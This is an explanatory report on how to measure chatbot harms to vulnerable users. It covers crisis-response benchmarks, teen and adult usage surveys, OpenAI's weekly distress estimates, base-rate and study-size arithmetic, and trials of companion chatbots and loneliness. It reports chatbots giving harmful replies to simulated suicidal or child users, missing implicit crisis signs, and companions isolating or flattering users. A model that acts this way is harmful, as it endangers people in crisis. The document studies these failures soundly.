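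Companion chats may be harder to judge than these. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) had 20 models classify 2,123 real Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The models could be effective at finding explicit harm but were limited at finding implicit harm, which would include a companion slowly isolating someone. MIRROR-Eval's judge could have made both kinds of error. It probably didn't make enough errors to create a gap between 10% and 92.5%, but it might easily have put products with close scores in the wrong order.

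### How realistic the simulated users are

Mental health practitioners reviewed MIRROR-Eval's invented users and their instructions, but that review doesn't show how the program playing them behaved over 20 turns. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians gave the simulated users an average of 3.4 out of 5 for realism as people with mental health problems and 2.9 for how realistically they talked.

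The simulated users also didn't follow their instructions closely. The researchers had told some to be guarded about their suicidal thoughts and others to be open, but clinicians' ratings of how much they disclosed matched the instructions only 37% of the time. A chatbot that does well in such a test may therefore have faced too few users who only hint at suicidal thoughts. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled explicit statements about suicide better than scattered signs of other mental health crises, which its testers called "missed breadcrumbs".

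Unlike a real person, a simulated user can't be comforted, lose interest or call a friend, so it keeps talking until the script ends. MIRROR-Eval also used only completed conversations, so if a product sometimes ended a dangerous chat permanently, that success might not have counted. The simulated users wrote partly in Singlish, Singapore's informal English, which chatbots trained mainly on American text may misread. Testers elsewhere would need to rerun the test in the language their own users write before assuming the same results.

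OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since July 2026, so the scores may no longer apply to the models their users get. Only repeating the test would show whether the newer models are better.

### What other tests found

Several groups have tested chatbots in other ways. For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, by Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), one researcher posed as three teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one with a substance problem. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) sent simulated users to Replika and Character.AI. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) put single questions to user-made characters. For *Fake Friend*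 (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, invented three 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues | 75 conversations with 25 chatbots | Appropriate replies: 22% from companion chatbots, 83% from general-purpose ones |
| Juneja and Lomidze | 1,586 exchanges on Character.AI, with nine simulated users | 35.7% of replies harmful |
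| Wei and colleagues | 5,000 difficult questions, asked twice over on each of 16 platforms | 65.1% of answers unsafe, against 17.7% for ordinary models |
| CCDH | 1,200 prompts to ChatGPT | More than half of responses harmful |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 conversations with three general-purpose models | 24% of clinicians' ratings at "high potential for harm" |

Brewster and colleagues provide the best support for MIRROR-Eval's main finding because their test has different weaknesses. Two pediatricians scored the conversations without knowing which chatbot had written them. Companion chatbots gave a referral in five of 45 conversations, and general-purpose ones in 22 of 30. But each chatbot had only one conversation per emergency, so the study is weak evidence about any single product. Nine of the 15 companion chatbots officially required users to be at least 18, which is a weak defense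 if they didn't check ages. Brewster told Science News, in *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, that without a comparison with real clinicians, it is hard to judge quality in general.

Juneja and Lomidze's 35.7% for Character.AI is closer to MIRROR-Eval's 85% to 92.5% than it appears, because it's a share of replies rather than of conversations. A chatbot that gave a harmful reply a third of the time would give six or seven in a 20-turn conversation.

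Wei and colleagues' 65.1% figure is broader and less relevant to vulnerable users because its 16 categories include risky financial advice, defamation and breaches of privacy. The researchers also chose the harder questions from an existing collection. They asked each question twice in a row and scored the two answers together, so a character had two chances to fail. They acknowledge that they didn't test longer conversations.

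CCDH tested whether ChatGPT would give harmful material to a child who asked for it. According to CCDH slides hosted by Better Internet for Kids (2026), the first harmful reply came after two minutes for two of the invented children and after 20 minutes for the third. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, by O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) of the Associated Press, adds some independent support, since the news agency reviewed more than three hours of the chats. For the invented child who self-harmed, the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* puts the rate of harmful replies at 44%. CCDH's test can't replace MIRROR-Eval's, because a chatbot could refuse every such request and still handle an unhappy child badly.

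Common Sense Media usually publishes a risk rating instead of a single rate. In *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), it worked with Stanford psychiatrists and rated Character.AI, Nomi and Replika unacceptable for under-18s. Its Youth AI Safety Institute gave ChatGPT for Teens the same rating in October 2026, using a stronger test design. Testers ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version, so differences in the results are more likely to reflect changes in the product. For five especially severe harms, the institute requires safe replies at least 95% of the time, and ChatGPT fell short on three. A product that passed 94% of those tests would still fail, which may be the right standard for a child in danger but can surprise someone who sees only the word "unacceptable".

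### Meta's tests of its rivals

The largest known test of this kind produced no public results. In June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had paid hundreds of contractors to pose as teenagers on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, of which hundreds concerned suicide and self-harm and at least 239 involved sex or romance.

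Meta called this responsible, industry-standard safety work and said it didn't use such comparisons to train its models. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, disagreed that it was standard and said safety could be a "cover for anticompetitive practices". Meta could answer part of that criticism by publishing the replies, which would be useful to parents whatever its motive was.

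The three rivals didn't know about the testing, and their terms of service forbid it. OpenAI's terms prohibit all unsolicited safety tests, which is a problem for independent researchers as well as competitors. Secret testing is scientifically useful because a company that knows about a test can prepare for it. But sending sexual prompts from accounts posing as children carries a separate risk. Some contractors feared that they were generating or preserving abuse material, though two lawyers who reviewed examples said they weren't abuse material. Anyone planning such a test should take legal advice first and exclude sexual role-play with simulated minors.

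Meta has also tested its own chatbots. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico in its lawsuit against the company, cited internal tests in which the chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time. That was the worst result, so headlines shouldn't present it as the overall rate.

### Why a test rate isn't the rate in ordinary use

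A 10% failure rate in MIRROR-Eval means the chatbot got five or more red flags in 10% of conversations with a simulated suicidal user, not in 10% of all conversations. Suppose one in every 1,000 conversations involved a suicidal user and the chatbot failed in 10% of those. It would then fail in 100 of every million conversations, or 0.01%, which could still be many people for a popular product.

Headlines often misstate what a percentage refers to. Voss (2026) describes a test by the AI company Scale AI in which chatbots failed to refer users to help in about 35% of conversations. The article's title, *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, presents this as the share of chatbots that failed, but every chatbot in the test could have failed some of the time.

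Even among suicidal users, the real rate could be higher than the test rate because real people hint, return for months and build up a history that the product retains. It could also be lower, because many would stop talking to a chatbot that replied badly or because their situations are less extreme than the ones researchers invent.

A chatbot's failure rate also depends on the mix of users in the test. MIRROR-Eval gave equal weight to suicidal thoughts and to planning, but far more people have such thoughts than make a plan. If nine in ten suicidal users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, GPT-5.5's failure rate would rise from 16.7% to 22% and Grok's would fall from 82.5% to 68.5%, even though both chatbots' replies would be the same.

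Meta dismissed The Wall Street Journal's test chats as manufactured. That is a reasonable objection to using such chats to estimate how often real teenagers see the same replies, but it doesn't refute the finding that the guardrails allowed those replies. To measure how often they occur in ordinary use, clinicians would have to score a random sample of real conversations, which only the companies have at present.

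## Estimating how many users are exposed and how many come to harm

Outsiders don't have a sample of real conversations scored for harm, so estimates of harm usually start from the number of people who use chatbots as companions. Published figures for the share of American teenagers who do this range from about 5% to 72%, mostly because researchers ask different questions.

### Surveys of teenagers

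The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025). Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) asked specifically about emotional support. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) asked students about their friends as well as themselves. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers children as young as nine. The Washington Times (2026) describes a study by the research organization RAND that includes young adults.

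| Survey | Sample | What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | 1,060 teenagers, 13–17 | Use of an "AI companion", including ChatGPT used as one | 72% ever; 52% at least a few times a month; 13% daily |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 1,458 teenagers, 13–17 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Laird and colleagues, 2025 | 1,030 high school students | Whether they *or a friend* had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year | 42% |
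| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 children, 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% ever; 4% daily |
| The same survey | The same children | Whom they would talk to first about feelings or personal problems | 5% chose a chatbot |
| RAND, 2026 | Ages 12–21 | Seeking a chatbot's advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2%, up from 13.1% a year earlier |

(Common Sense Media gives the shares who discuss feelings as 37% and 5% of children who use AI. The table converts them to shares of all children.)

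The 72% is probably too high for companion use in the ordinary sense, because Robb and Mann's definition covered chatting about "anything on your mind". A few months later, Pew found that only 64% of teenagers used any chatbot at all. Klein's *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (2025) reports that Robb has wondered whether some teenagers confused companions with ChatGPT in general. The sample may also matter a little, since EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) notes that 341 of the 1,060 teenagers came from a panel that wasn't randomly recruited.

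The figure for a particular app is much lower. ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* cites a finding that 14% of lower- and middle-income teenagers use Character.AI. Richer teenagers are less likely to use it, so the share of all teenagers must be below 14%.

The words "or a friend" in Laird and colleagues' question could explain most of the difference between their 42% and Pew's 12%. Suppose 12% of students use AI this way and each student knows the habits of three friends. If use were independent among friends, 40% of students could truthfully answer yes. The 19% figure for romantic relationships with AI came from the same question, so it doesn't show that one in five students has had one.

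Pew's 12% could be too low. Pew recruited teenagers through their parents, and the parents of 449 of the 2,067 eligible teenagers didn't consent. Some teenagers may also hesitate to admit such use in a survey their parents know about, since only 18% of parents said they would be fine with it. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* found that about one in five students had used chatbots for emotional support. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, those students answered anonymously at school. That may have made them more candid.

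### From trying a companion to relying on one

In Robb and Mann's survey, 9% of teenagers regarded an AI companion as a friend or best friend and 8% used one for romance or flirting. Six percent of companion users, or about 4% of all teenagers, spent more time with AI companions than with friends. Roughly 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, so a headline based on the survey could report either that 15 million teenagers have tried a companion or that fewer than a million spend more time with companions than with friends.

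None of these questions directly measures emotional dependence, because a teenager can use a companion daily without being distressed when it is unavailable. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey does measure "AI dependency", and 29% of the children who used AI met at least one of its three criteria. But one criterion is finding homework difficult without AI, which has little to do with companionship.

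A percentage can also change meaning when a reporter leaves out the group it describes. One in three *companion users* had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. That is about 24% of all teenagers, and half of those who had done it had done it only once or twice. Klein writes that about a third of companion users find the chats more satisfying than time with friends, but in Robb and Mann's report, 10% of teenagers found them more satisfying and another 21% found them about as satisfying.

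News summaries from late 2026 need the same care. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four out of five teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. A reader could easily take this to mean that 80% seek emotional support, but the Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports the uses separately. Four in five students had used some type of AI, nearly three in five had used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, and just over one in ten talked to it for companionship. The nearly three in five may include students who felt this way but were using AI for homework.

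Small differences between surveys may not reflect a real change in use. Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey found that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot. That October, Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reported that the organization's figure for the same ages was nearly half. The share of children who had tried chatbots is unlikely to have fallen by then, so the difference probably comes from the samples or the questions. The rise in the RAND study is more believable because its researchers asked a similar question in both years. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, covers a newer Gallup survey about relationships online, in person and with AI. Its results can't be compared with these without checking how Gallup defined a companion.

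### Surveys of adults

About one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share is one in five among those under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* gives a higher figure for a broader question, with 27% of adult internet users having had "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. A third of those, or 9% of adult internet users, considered the AI a friend.

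These surveys provide little information about vulnerable adults. Someone in a psychotic episode is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, and a person with dementia may not remember which app they used. Surveys limited to people with mental health problems can also be hard to compare with the others. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 12% of young people with these problems used generative AI for mental health support. RAND's figure for *all* young people was higher, at 19.2%, but it covered seeking advice when stressed. This is a much broader category than mental health support, which could explain the difference.

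### Bad experiences reported by users

Surveys can also count bad experiences. In Robb and Mann's survey, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, most of them only once or twice. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen something they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

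These figures don't measure how many children are harmed, because a child may feel uncomfortable when a chatbot correctly asks about suicide and feel fine when it flatters them into isolation. The 2026 survey also found that 39% of children who had discussed their feelings with AI had received information about where to get mental health support. The other 61% didn't necessarily need a referral, since many may have been talking about an argument or a bad grade.

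### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show certain signs of trouble in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on Sam Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users, as reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
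|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, which also covers suicidal thoughts and implicit signs |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the three groups together would count some people twice, because they overlap.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and searched real conversations for matches. It acknowledged that catching a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false alarms. But it didn't publish its detection system's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the true numbers might be from the estimates.

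The 560,000 figure is OpenAI's estimate of the number of people whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them may not have asked for help, since a man in a manic episode might, for example, be asking for a business plan. The estimate therefore does not support Windows Central's description of them as people "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help".

The estimates describe ChatGPT's users but don't measure its effect on them. More than 1% of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year, according to the federal government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will therefore have many suicidal users, even if it harms none of them. The attachment figure is slightly different because it concerns attachment to ChatGPT itself, but it still doesn't show whether those users were lonely before they started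 using it.

The estimates also can't be turned into a yearly total. That total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, and about 62 million if they were different people every week. The true total must lie between these, and OpenAI could narrow the range by counting each account once over a whole year.

In OpenAI's automated tests, the new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary users. Multiplying it by 1.2 million, which gives 108,000 people a week, is therefore not a sound way to estimate how many suicidal users get responses that fall short of those standards.

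OpenAI described these figures as initial estimates that could change substantially. It also said later measurements might not be comparable, so a lower figure in a future report could reflect a new definition rather than fewer people in danger.

### How often an alert would be right

When a condition is rare, even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the users who are at risk, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of the others. Suppose also that 0.15% of users are at risk. Among a million users:

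- 1,500 are at risk, and the detector flags 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 aren't at risk, and the detector flags 1% of them, or 9,985.
- It flags 11,335 people in total, of whom 1,350, or about 12%, are at risk.

Among 800 million users, that would mean about eight million false alarms a week. False alarms matter little if the chatbot responds by gently asking whether the person is safe, but a great deal if the company calls the police.

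Flagging everyone at risk would raise the share of correct alerts only from 12% to 13%, while raising specificity to 99.9% would increase it to 57%. A company that wants to alert parents or emergency services therefore needs to focus on reducing false alarms, perhaps by having trained staff read the flagged chats, even though this may mean missing more people who need help.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's 0.15%. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if none of them were suicidal, so OpenAI must have used a more specific detector or corrected for errors. If the 0.15% was a raw count from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms and the true figure would be about 0.06%. The true figure could also be higher than 0.15%, because people planning suicide may never mention it to ChatGPT.

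### How many users would die anyway

The background rate is how often an outcome would occur among users if chatbots had no effect. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If that were the background rate among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week.

This assumes that users resemble the world's population, but they differ somewhat in age, nationality and health, and some may have come to ChatGPT because they were already in distress. At a rate of six deaths per 100,000 the total would be 48,000, and at 14 it would be 112,000.

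The known cases number in the dozens, and not all of the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI involve a death. If ChatGPT had caused 50 suicides in a year, they would add 0.07% to the expected 72,000. Chance could easily move the yearly total by 500 in either direction, so nobody could detect those 50 deaths in the statistics.

A much larger effect could also go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause 720 extra deaths a year, many times the number of known cases. Most of those deaths would never lead to a lawsuit. The known cases would also look the same if ChatGPT prevented more suicides than it caused.

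Dozens of known cases therefore neither prove nor rule out an excess of deaths. Reporters can't estimate the total by counting lawsuits, and having few lawsuits relative to users doesn't show that a company's product is safe.

### How large a study would have to be

Suppose researchers want to find out whether chatbot use raises the annual suicide rate from 10 to 12 per 100,000. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, they would need about 4.3 million users and 4.3 million non-users. They would expect about 520 deaths among the users and 430 among the non-users.

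No experiment will be that large, and an ethics committee would probably not let researchers assign people to a chatbot they suspected of causing suicides. Detecting a doubling of the rate, from 10 to 20, would take far fewer people, about 235,000 in each group. Detecting the same 20% rise in a population at ten times the risk, such as some groups of psychiatric patients, would take about 430,000 in each group.

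Researchers could compare existing users with people who don't use chatbots, but people who choose companion chatbots already differ from those who don't, and a large sample wouldn't remove this selection problem. If lonely people are more likely to use them, researchers who studied 100 million people would measure the effect of loneliness very precisely and might mistake it for the effect of chatbots.

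National statistics are too crude to show how many users come to harm. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a tenth of the population used companion chatbots and their suicide rate rose by 20% as a result, the national total would rise by about 1,000, or 2%. The total has changed by more than that in several recent years for other reasons.

Comparing people who died by suicide with similar living people would be far more practical. If a fifth of the living group used chatbots for emotional support, researchers could detect a 20% higher risk among users with about 2,800 people in each group. Fewer than a tenth of the suicides in the United States in a year would be enough, but somebody would have to record whether each person had used a chatbot.

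### What official records capture

American death certificates record the cause and manner of death, but have no standard code for chatbot use. The National Violent Death Reporting System, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, adds details from coroners, medical examiners and the police, such as a recent breakup or a known mental illness. Its written summaries might mention a chatbot if an investigator noticed that the person had used one. Researchers can search those summaries, but a summary that doesn't mention a chatbot is weak evidence that the person didn't use one.

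Coroners in England and Wales can examine online activity in more depth. In 2022 a coroner found that social media content had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, who was 14. Coroners can also publish warnings when they believe action could prevent future deaths. Their inquiries can reveal a lot about one person, but they don't investigate every suicide in the same depth, so counting the inquiries that mention a chatbot would produce another selected set of cases.

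Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely heavily on news reports. They are useful for finding cases and noticing new kinds of failure. But a sudden increase in entries could come from more harm, more lawsuits or more journalists covering the subject, and the databases don't record how many people used each product safely.

Health records can capture breakdowns and suicide attempts, which are much more common than deaths and therefore easier to study. The searches in Denmark and Tennessee had to rely on doctors' free-text notes, because the records had no standard field for chatbot use. Families often can't provide the missing information. Most of the young people in the RAND study who sought a chatbot's advice hadn't told anyone, according to The Washington Times.

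Records would be better if every suicide investigation and psychiatric assessment included the same question: did the person use a chatbot for company, emotional support or advice about their problems? The form should distinguish "no" from "not asked". If the answer is yes, the form should also include the product, the dates of use, whether the person discussed suicide with the chatbot and whether anyone has preserved the chats. An incident database should give each person one permanent entry, so that a news story, a lawsuit and a medical case report about the same death don't count as three deaths.

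Companies would have to supply the rest of the data. When someone stops using their account, OpenAI can't tell from the account alone whether they died or lost interest. An independent body could match consenting users' accounts with death and hospital records and publish only the totals, broken down by age and product. It would also need records on similar people who don't use chatbots.

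## Measuring what companion use does to loneliness and wellbeing

Loneliness is far easier to study than suicide because it is common, a short questionnaire can measure it, and it can change within weeks. Researchers still disagree about whether companion chatbots make people more or less lonely, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they designed their studies.

### Surveys, follow-up studies, natural experiments and trials

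Surveys that question people once often find that companion users are worse off. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of 30 people in romances with AI, summarizes earlier research as finding companion use "robustly associated with lower well-being", especially among people who confide in and rely on the chatbot more. An association like this is weak evidence that companion use lowers well-being.

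A survey could make a helpful companion app look harmful if lonely people are more likely to use it. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are lonely. Thirty percent of the lonely adults and 10% of the others use a companion app, which has no effect on anyone. Of the 140 users, 60 (43%) are lonely, compared with 140 (16%) of the 860 non-users, so a survey would find users more than twice as likely to be lonely. If the app instead ended loneliness for ten of the 60 lonely users, 36% of users would still be lonely, more than twice the rate among non-users.

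In this town loneliness leads to use, which researchers call reverse causation. This is one form of selection. Another occurs when something else affects both loneliness and use. Moving to a new city, for instance, could make someone lonelier and more likely to try a companion. The Jed Foundation's late-2026 figures on students also don't show whether those who used AI when sad, stressed or lonely felt better or worse afterward.

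In a follow-up study, researchers question the same people at least twice. They can then compare users and non-users who were equally lonely at the start, which removes much of the distortion in the example but not the effect of whatever happens in between. Someone who gets divorced in March may use the app more and feel lonelier by June, even if the app didn't contribute to it.

A natural experiment uses a change that users didn't choose. Character.AI's decision to stop under-18s from chatting in November 2025 could provide one, if researchers compared 17-year-old users with 18-year-old users before and after. The two groups probably had similar reasons for using the app. But some 17-year-olds will have lied about their age or switched to ChatGPT, and suddenly losing a companion isn't the same as never having had one. A weaker approach is to compare each person's Reddit posts before and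 after they take up a companion. But people may take one up just when their lives are changing, and their posts don't measure their health.

In a randomized trial, chance decides which treatment each person gets. If few people drop out, neither selection nor reverse causation can easily explain a difference between the groups at the end. But the trial measures only the effect of what was assigned by chance. If everyone gets a chatbot and chance decides only whether it uses voice or text, the trial can't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

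### The four-week ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they enrolled, 981 completed the study. Their average age was 40, and most had never used a companion app.

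The study randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. A third of participants used text, a third used a neutral, professional voice, and a third used a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Within each third, one group discussed a personal topic every day, such as what they were most grateful for, another discussed an impersonal topic every day, and the last talked about whatever they liked.

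The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with and closeness to other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The table shows differences at the end of the study, in points on each scale, adjusted for starting scores. The first three results columns also adjust for how long people used ChatGPT. "Heavier use" means one standard deviation (SD, a measure of how much people vary) more time per day.

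| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | Heavier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socializing with people (0–5) | No clear difference | +0.03, possibly chance | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
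| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

These effects are small. The loneliness score is the average of eight questions, so a rise of 0.03 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step on one question. The differences in dependence are larger, but participants' dependence was very low at the start, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

Headlines reported that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Fang and colleagues call this a correlation in their abstract, but in one heading they write that daily use "impacts" loneliness. The trial can't show that. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or talk, and what to talk about, but participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes a day. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also finished the month lonelier. Adjusting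 for loneliness at the start doesn't help, because the friend hadn't left yet. To test the effect of heavy use, the researchers would have had to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to, say, an hour.

The comparison between voice and text has a less obvious problem, which is that the researchers adjusted for time spent using ChatGPT even though the voice itself affected that time. People given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 minutes for text. The adjustment removed part of the voice's effect. It also lost the benefit of random assignment, because it compared people in different groups who happened to spend equally long with ChatGPT and who may differ in other ways. For a company deciding whether to offer a voice, the unadjusted difference between the groups is more useful because it includes any harm from the extra time.

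Participants also became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less over the month. Neither change is good evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because no group went without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), reports from the same data that people who socialized less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and that people who used it more tended to socialize less by the end (−0.217). But the people who had socialized least at the start tended to socialize a little more by the end, so the two correlations don't show that isolated people used the chatbot and became more isolated.

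That improvement may not mean much either, because someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually bad week will probably score better a month later, whatever they do in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make almost any product for lonely people look effective unless the study also follows a similar group who don't use it.

### What OpenAI's own data add

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use. They ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as users seeking support or the chatbot using pet names. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for up to three months.

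Most of the heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional conversation was concentrated among about a tenth of these users, and for a few it appeared in more than half their conversations. Over time, the share of conversations that were emotional stayed flat or fell for most users but rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

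Comparing this data with the trial gives an example of selection. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the difference disappeared, and text conversations were, if anything, more emotional. The trial restricted what two-thirds of its participants talked about, so it isn't a perfect check, but anyone relying on the ordinary data alone would probably have wrongly attributed the emotional talk to the voice feature.

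The platform data can't show whether anyone's wellbeing changed. The survey asked people how they viewed ChatGPT, such as whether they considered it a friend, and included only those who chose to answer a pop-up. OpenAI employees worked on both papers, and outsiders can't check the underlying conversations.

### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first looked at app reviews. Nearly 20% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive. But people who get nothing from an app may delete it without reviewing it, so reviews can make a product look more helpful than it is. De Freitas and colleagues also warn against drawing causal conclusions from the ratings.

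In one of the experiments that followed, adults were randomly assigned a 15-minute activity and rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after it.

| How people spent 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a companion chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing, without a device | 41.2 | 46.1 |

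The chatbot did about as well as a human stranger, which doesn't show that it would do as well as a friend. The comparison with doing nothing makes the chatbot look better than it should, because 15 minutes without a phone made people lonelier. The groups were also small, at 37 to 58 people each. The researchers recruited 601 people and excluded about half for failing comprehension checks, although the results were similar when they kept those who had failed only the most confusing question.

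A later experiment with 1,381 adults is more convincing because everybody talked to a chatbot. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a businesslike assistant, but didn't fall with a chatbot that would only do arithmetic, unit conversions and grammar. People who talked to the companion felt far more "heard", and De Freitas and colleagues believe this explains most of the relief. Participants who rate their loneliness just before and after talking to a companion can guess what the researchers hope to find. In another experiment, however, the team asked about loneliness only afterward and still found the benefit.

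It is much less clear that the relief from loneliness lasts. In a seven-day study, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and 362 others only filled in a daily questionnaire. The companion group's average loneliness score was 36.6 before each chat and 30.7 after. Loneliness also declined over the week in the questionnaire-only group.

The researchers compared the questionnaire group's scores with the companion users' scores right after a chat, when any benefit would be greatest. The scores from before each chat are a better guide to whether the previous day's conversation still helped. The questionnaire group averaged about 35 on the three of seven days the paper reports, slightly lower than the companion group's pre-chat average of 36.6. This comparison is rough because it doesn't cover the same days, but it gives no sign that the relief lasted until the next chat.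 More people dropped out of the companion group (23%, against 14%), probably because taking part took more time. The results held when the researchers included the dropouts.

### Trials of warmer and more flattering chatbots

A larger trial lasted long enough to distinguish better mood from better health. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They worked at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

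The researchers used one of Meta's open models and changed its manner with a "steering vector", a pattern added to the model's internal activity. Adding more of the pattern made the chatbot joke, express feelings and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings of the vector. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

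Right after a conversation, the warmer chatbots improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than the colder ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no measurable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (estimated effect 0 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to +0.05). The result for loneliness and social connection was similar, and memory made no difference to either outcome.

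This is better evidence than a small study that finds no effect, because the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large average effect in either direction. About 90% of participants also stayed to the end. But the trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't show that having a chatbot makes no difference.

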